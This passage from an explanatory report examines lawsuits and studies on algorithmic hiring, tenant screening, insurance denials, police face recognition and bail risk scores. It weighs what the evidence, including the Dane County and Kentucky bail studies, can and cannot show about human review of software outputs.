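Lin tested this reasoning with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know this and don't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Mobley himself graduated from Morehouse, one of those colleges. Removing an applicant's name doesn't hide their race, because models can infer it from details like this. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, models inferred race from membership of a Morehouse alumni network, although they favoured the Black candidates.

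Workday has argued that its software does not recommend or screen out applicants, and that each customer decides whether and how to use it. Lin replied in May 2025 that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. She let Mobley notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation, so that they could join the age claim. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining.

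This permission, called preliminary collective certification, requires little evidence. Workday can later ask the court to split up the group, for instance if employers turn out to have used the tools too differently for one trial to cover them all.

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed, but Lin rejected the argument, the trade publication HR Dive reported. In July 2026 she also refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

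On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as past medical leave, to screen out disabled people. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

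Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and does not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But an employer may see a gap in employment as a lack of experience when the applicant was out of work because of illness.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone. The audits of language models cannot show this either, because they did not test Workday's products. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but on 1 June 2026 the court ruled that lawyer–client confidentiality protects the results, so the company does not have to hand them over.

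### SafeRent's score for tenants

The main tenant-screening case raised the same question about a vendor whose customer makes the final decision. SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a government housing voucher, was denied an apartment in 2021 after SafeRent's report recommended rejecting her. She and other applicants sued, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers.

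If the rent is, for example, $1,600 a month and the voucher pays $1,200, the tenant owes only $400. Unpaid credit-card bills may be a reasonable warning about a tenant who owes the full $1,600, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the landlord will receive the $1,200 that a public agency pays.

SafeRent replied that landlords, not the company, decided whom to accept, but in 2023 the judge let the fair-housing claims proceed. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. Under its terms, for five years SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score. The company admitted no wrongdoing and said it still believed its scores complied with the law. As in the Workday case, no court found that the score was discriminatory.

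### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, two job applicants avoid having to prove discrimination by suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law written mainly for credit bureaus and background checks. The law covers information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute mistakes with the agency.

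The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside their applications and uses it to score how likely they are to succeed, without giving them these rights. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. The source of the data could matter a good deal, because a company that assembles files on people and sells assessments of them looks like a reporting agency, while one that processes an employer's own applications looks more like a software supplier.

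If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see and correct the information behind a score even if the score is fair to every group. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that such scores can be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the law without it.

### Proving that software chose whom to dismiss

Someone who loses a job may not know whether software was involved. Twenty-six people sued Meta in 2026, alleging that it used AI tools to choose whom to lay off and that the tools selected them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the dismissals. The plaintiffs could not yet show how Meta had chosen them because, in Orrick's words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit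 shows that if AI fires you* (2026) reports the ruling, which did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

To prove their case, the workers would need to show that Meta used a tool, that the tool affected the list of names, and that it treated disability or leave as a reason for dismissal. They could start by comparing layoff rates for people who had and had not taken leave, but this would not show whether a program or a manager caused any difference. The employer usually holds the records that could show this.

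These workers had also signed arbitration agreements, as most American workers have, so they must bring their claims individually and in private. Evidence that one worker obtains about a tool may therefore never reach the others. But the applicants suing Workday have been able to combine their claims in open court.

### Federal retreat and state rules

While these cases went forward, the federal government stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, the doctrine on which several of them depend. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set a policy of eliminating this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order applied to the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission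 (EEOC), the agency that handles complaints of job discrimination. A year earlier, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory that the law could cover Workday.

The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Lin certified the age group in the Workday case three weeks after Trump signed the order. But applicants now have to find the evidence and pay for the case without the EEOC's help, and the evidence is harder to find when they don't know that software scored them.

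Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in employment decisions. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules, in force since October 2025, that apply existing discrimination law to automated employment decisions. The rules treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, much as Lin did, and require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years.

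The California rules also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This gives companies a reason to test their software, but the June ruling on Workday's results suggests that they may be able to keep unfavourable findings private if lawyers direct the testing. A company that cites its tests in its defence would normally have to disclose them.

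## Health coverage denials and police face matches: when the human check fails

Workday and SafeRent both argued that their customers, not their software, decided whom to reject. American health insurers and police forces can also point to a person, since a doctor signs each medical denial and a detective is supposed to investigate before arresting anyone. In some well-documented cases, the doctor or detective added almost nothing to the software's output. It is harder to establish how often this happens, and the most quoted figure, the share of denials that patients overturn on appeal, doesn't measure it.

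### Cigna's batches

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, whose plans covered about 18 million people, had a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The software compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. It applies a fixed rule, as Robodebt and MiDAS did, and involves no prediction. Doctors then sign the denials in batches, according to former employees quoted by Consumer Action (2023).

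Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

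At that speed, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors therefore did not have time to review the files properly.

These figures come from company documents and interviews with former staff. They show that the doctors did not read the files, but not how many denials were wrong, since doctors who read the files would still have denied some of the mismatched claims. Most of the claims were for tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay such a bill rather than appeal.

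### How nH Predict estimates a stay

UnitedHealth's software makes a prediction about older patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, where they receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth covers many of them through Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. The plan pays for the stay only while the patient needs that level of care.

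The software, nH Predict, estimates how long the stay will last. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients, according to the lawsuit described by Medical Economics. Past stays are an imperfect guide to what a patient needs. If insurers ended some of them too early, the model's estimates would also tend to be too short.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains who sees the estimate. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses it to help set the date for checking whether the patient still qualifies. The coordinator can extend the stay but cannot refuse it, and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The company says its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth,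 which does this work, has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 doctors.

Even on this account, the software can affect who loses coverage. Suppose two similar patients have predicted stays of 14 and 25 days, and the coordinator schedules a review near the end of each predicted stay. The first patient faces a possible denial 11 days sooner, although the doctor who signs it may never have seen either prediction.

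Press reports describe the software as having a stronger influence. The news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Brown (2023) adds that staff were told they could lose their jobs for missing the goal. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though managers may have measured an average over many patients. If the reports are right, coordinators had little room for the clinical judgment that UnitedHealth says determines the schedule.

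### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that the tool had a "90% error rate". They allege it did so because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide for planning care and is not used for coverage decisions, and that the suit has no merit, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

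In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are contract claims, based on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the coverage decisions. The court therefore must determine who made those decisions, not whether each patient should have received more care.

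The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the software's purpose, the expected savings and how it evaluated coordinators, but not the source code or data. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, it is unclear from this figure how much of the increase the software caused.

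The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs' 90% is the share of appeals that patients won. If an insurer issued 100,000 denials, the plaintiffs' figures would mean that 200 patients appealed and 180 won.

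| If the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed were | Wrong denials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 180 | 0.18% |
| Half wrong | 50,080 | 50% |
| All wrong | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The same appeal results are consistent with every row. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here patients determine which outcomes are seen by choosing whether to appeal. Those with a strong case or a determined doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an equally strong case and never appeal.

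A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was unreasonable. The patient's doctor may have sent records that the insurer lacked, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the claim. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. Measuring the error rate would require independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

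### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely made doctors ask for permission before treating someone. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring permission in six states for a short list of services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Under this pilot, called WISeR, one technology company in each state uses AI to help assess the requests, and a clinician must review every denial. If a doctor treats first and bills later, the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

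Early figures from Texas suggest that a human check can matter. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first. If they reviewed all of those requests, then unlike an appeal rate, this result doesn't depend on who chose to complain. The figures don't show whether the remaining 16% should have been refused.

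Other states look worse. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and ordered a corrective plan. A high denial rate could also mean that CMS picked services that doctors overuse, and nobody has published an independent check of the refusals.

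The delays are better documented. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but the Office of Senator Cantwell (2026) reported that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days, and that almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections in April. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter in early February. The contractor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS's letters to the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Some failures favoured patients. For example, the Ohio contractor told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

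CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves. If the share is 10% and a procedure costs $1,000, the company earns $100 by refusing it and nothing by approving it. If the patient wins an appeal, the company loses the $100. A poor quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%, so a wrong refusal that nobody appeals would still bring in at least $90.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for some claims. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for each state's denial and appeal rates (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal.

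### From a ranked list to a line-up

Police use face recognition to identify an unknown suspect from an image. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, does the same for every photo in a large database, and returns a ranked list of the closest faces. An examiner then picks a candidate or rejects them all. Unless the software requires a minimum similarity, some face will rank first even if the suspect isn't in the database. Larger databases also contain closer lookalikes. If one person in a million resembles the suspect closely enough for the software to confuse the two, a database of 10 million people contains about ten such lookalikes.

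A detective may then show a witness the candidate's photo among several others. This line-up is meant to test the suspicion against the witness's memory, but the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, while the people in the other photos may look much less like the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the line-up, a witness with a good memory may pick the lookalike. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, called this using a computer "to create a rigged lineup". The match and the identification now seem to be two pieces of evidence in the case file, but both come from the same resemblance.

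### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit store. A face search flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man on the security video, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). A detective put the photo in a line-up. The person who picked out Williams had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the security video, so the identification relied on the same footage as the face search.

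A magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving out information, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and two children and held him for about 30 hours. An examiner, a detective, a witness and a magistrate each had a chance to prevent the arrest.

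Detroit police say they later adopted a policy requiring three people to approve a match and allowing officers to use it only as a tip, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. But officers could still turn the tip into an identification by holding a line-up. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking, although the carjacker was not visibly pregnant.

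Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match and the line-up that directly follows it. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. Examiners must also disclose anything that makes a search less reliable, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The city must audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain a warrant, and a court will enforce the agreement for four years, WXYZ reported. Searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The drop will expose fewer people to a false match, but it doesn't show whether the remaining searches are more accurate.

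The highest recent count of wrongful arrests based on false face matches in the United States is fifteen. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* lists Robert Dillon, who is white, as the fifteenth person arrested and notes that most of the others were Black. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented by March 2026. Both counts are minimums because police often don't have to disclose that they used a face search. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

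### Time, evidence and the cost of a mistake

Lack of time explains Cigna's denials but not Williams's arrest, which came more than a year after the theft. Requiring reviewers to spend longer on each case would not have helped Williams unless someone had also looked for evidence that didn't come from the video. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned not to rely on the match alone.

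In both settings, the human check depends on what the reviewer sees. Cigna's doctors saw a flag but not the patient's file, and the witness in Detroit saw a face that the software had already selected. Neither is a clear case of automation bias, because the reviewer had little contrary information to overlook. The doctors' role in the nH Predict case is still disputed. UnitedHealth says its doctors examine each patient's clinical information, while the plaintiffs say the software decided.

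The people who made or approved these decisions lost little when they were wrong. A patient who doesn't appeal pays the bill or goes without care, while the insurer keeps the money. A wrongly arrested person can lose much more. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent months in jail, and ACLU of Georgia describes a woman who lost her job and was still trying to recover five years later. Detroit paid Williams more than four years after his arrest, but the money came from the city.

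## What judges do with risk scores

The best field evidence on what reviewers usually do with a program's advice comes from American bail hearings. Wrongful arrests and batch denials are a poor guide because they become public when something has gone wrong. At a bail hearing, a judge decides within minutes whether someone police have just arrested can go home before trial. Many judges see a risk score first, and the courts record who later misses a hearing or is arrested again.

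### The Dane County trial

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, began what the trial's designers believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. It used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which defendants must pay before they can go home, or a signature bond, which requires no money up front, only a signed promise to return.

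In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Only in even-numbered cases did the judge receive a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record they were based on. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers for both sides could speak.

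One judge, Commissioner Jason Hanson, conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings in this trial, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The trial therefore included many defendants but hardly any judges, and another judge might have used the printout differently.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed analysis. It covers the first arrest in the study for each of 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled, and presents the results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings. A 2024 preprint of the paper gives the counts behind the comparison of the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations.

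| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about three out of four cases after seeing the printout, and in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. The printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, and the high rate of agreement is not in itself evidence that the judge was deferring to the tool. The overall level of leniency was the same, with signature bonds given in 705 cases in each group, so if the printout changed anything, it changed who got them.

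Hanson's account helps explain why the effect was small. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and then at the record behind it. He said he paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came more from a debate about community standards than from evidence. He also said that the PSA used most of the facts he already considered important. As he got to know the tool, he felt better able to guess the scores in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups of cases more alike and hide some of the tool's effect.

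### How a random printout solves the problem of unseen outcomes

To test whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers needed to count mistakes. They defined a false negative as a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and a false positive as cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. The court's records contain the false negatives, but nobody can observe the false positives, which is the problem of selective labels again.

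Random assignment gets around this, at least for comparing decisions with and without the printout. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for the same 1,891 people show how. (The 2025 paper used slightly updated data.)

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime recorded | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime recorded | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
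| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Because printouts were assigned to cases at random, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. These people either got a signature bond, and so appear in the second row, or got cash bail needlessly, which is a false positive. The second row is 0.7 percentage points higher with the printout, so needless cash bail must be about 0.7 points lower. The researchers can estimate this difference without knowing how many false positives either group had.

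False negatives were 1.1 points lower with the printout, so by these counts mistakes were about 1.7 points lower in total. That difference could easily be due to chance, because a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The printout could have modestly reduced or increased mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, found no statistically significant change in false positives, false negatives or the two combined.

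The full trial gives little reason to think that more data would have revealed a benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises its final results. The printout moved decisions towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, it cut the share who got a signature bond from 58% to 45%, and most of the others had to post $500 or less. But 28% of defendants in cases with a printout committed a new crime, compared with 27% in cases without one. Missed hearings, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

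Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail made little difference to defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The second explanation can account for the unchanged crime rate, but not for why the judge's accuracy did not improve. A judge who got better at identifying who would be arrested again would have scored better on Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure even if bail deterred no one.

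In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less in cases with a printout, so defendants may have been treated more consistently, even though the decisions were no more accurate. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would have widened an existing gap.

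Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect. In January 2020, four years before the final results, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, 2019). In February 2026 a national programme chose the county for a year of outside help with reviewing its pretrial system (WisPolitics, *Dane County*, 2026).

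### The PSA without the judge

The PSA's accuracy without a judge is harder to estimate because no defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so comparing their accuracy depends only on the cases where they disagree. In the group without printouts, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people from whom the PSA would have required cash bail, and the court knows how those people behaved. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people to whom the PSA would have given signature bonds, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had been given them.

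The researchers therefore calculated a range, from the assumption most favourable to the PSA to the one most favourable to the judge. In the worst case for the judge, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble. Even then, the PSA would have produced more false positives if more than 89 of its 195 stayed out of trouble. That is likely, since 70% of all the people with signature bonds in that group did.

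Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined version of this reasoning, found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. They conclude that the PSA was less accurate than the judge, but that depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime, the judge did better. Below that ratio the overall result is inconclusive, although the PSA alone made significantly more mistakes in total about non-white defendants. The PSA did not do clearly better than the judge at any ratio the researchers tried. Someone who thinks a missed crime is the worse mistake, as the estimates that Chouldechova cites imply, could not tell from this trial which did better.

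They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too chose bail more often than the judge did, and the additional people it chose bail for would have stayed out of trouble if released.

### Sixty-two judges and the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a much larger study, reached a less flattering conclusion about judges. It analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. The city had built its own points formula, which recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release, sometimes with check-ins, for everyone else. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Dane County's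 judge departed from recommendations about as often when he saw the printout, rejecting 11% of those for a signature bond and 48% of those for cash bail.

Some overrides reflect a different view of how many people to jail. A judge who thinks the city detains too many people will override the tool even if they agree with it about who is riskiest. To separate judgment about risk from this preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 with the lowest scores. On this test, a judge who differed from the algorithm only in wanting to release more people would do as well as the algorithm, and one who also noticed something useful that it lacked would do better.

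Some of the 85 people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in their 2018 bail study, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released nearly everyone below a given score. For each score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

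The actual rate of misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9%, on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% would have done better by choosing at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

Another of the study's estimates explains how experienced judges could, surprisingly, do worse than chance. If the city had released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those the judges actually released. The 17% whom the judges kept in jail must therefore have been safer, on average, than the 83% they let go. The figures imply that about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, but that number is very sensitive to the line that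 the researchers extended, so it is weak evidence by itself. Releasing everyone would still have raised the number of people who misbehaved, from about 13 to almost 15 of every 100 arrested.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and their experience, sex, race, politics and legal background didn't clearly set them apart. The only exception was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, though this estimate is rough because there were so few judges.

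The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Each judge received a report with details such as the defendant's address and any special concerns that staff had noted. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to risk, and too little to the staff's concerns, which are more informative. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges said they paid attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker ones gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race.

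Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive. They also considered whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal. Judges who cared mainly about violent crime, for example, might look unskilled on a measure that includes missed hearings. But when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the result barely changed, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness.

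### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, at least on false positives, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. The release rate may explain much of this difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA at its own threshold, which in Dane County meant recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. A tool that recommends bail for more people will usually recommend it needlessly for more people, even if it ranks them well by risk.

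An example with invented numbers shows how the same tool could lose one comparison and win the other. Of 100 defendants, 25 would commit a new crime if released without bail.

| | Judge | Tool at its own threshold | Tool at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given cash bail | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Would have committed a new crime | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Cash bail was needless | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| New crimes missed | 17 | 13 | 15 |
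| All mistakes | 34 | 38 | 30 |

The tool is better than the judge at telling who is risky, but its strict threshold hides this. The middle column is relevant to a county deciding whether to adopt the tool's recommendations as they stand, and the last column to a researcher comparing how well the judge and the formula predict behaviour. The Dane County results don't include the comparison in the last column, so they can't show that the judge predicted behaviour better.

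The comparison at equal release rates has its own weakness, because it describes a policy that nobody has proposed. It gives the algorithm 62 thresholds, one to match each judge, while a city that automated its bail decisions would presumably use a single threshold.

The two places also used different formulas. The mid-Atlantic city had built one from its own records, while Dane County used a national one that seems to have worked poorly there. Hanson may have been as good as the top tenth of the city's judges. Every judge in the city saw the algorithm's advice, so that study can't show whether the advice helped them. A tool can improve a judge's decisions even if the judge would do better still by always following it.

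### Kentucky and the cover that a recommendation provides

Both studies treat the tool mainly as a source of information. A recommendation can also change decisions by protecting the judge from blame. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using a change in Kentucky law. Court staff phoned a judge soon after each arrest to describe the case, and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

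After the law introduced a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share of them released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no such rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges already knew the risk levels on which the recommendation was based, which suggests that they did not use the tool only for information.

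The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could have caused part of the increase. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points got the recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. Albright compared the gap between such defendants before and after the law, and allowed for the roughly one case in five in which judges had previously ignored the risk level. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for these marginal cases. As a check, Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

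Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed for only one kind of mistake. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have been harmless. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it, while a recommendation to detain would make release riskier for the judge's career. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

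The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. They rule out that the recommendation worked only by giving judges new information about risk. They don't easily show whether a judge wanted protection from blame, thought the legislature should be obeyed, or didn't want the bother of giving a reason. Whatever the motive, the threshold had a great deal of influence. Kentucky set it at 14 points, so the recommendation to release covered 90% of defendants. Albright calculates that, with the same risk score, a threshold of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

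In a 2019 paper on the same law, Albright reported that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Giving both the same recommendation can therefore still widen the gap between Black and white defendants.

### The gains that practice has not delivered

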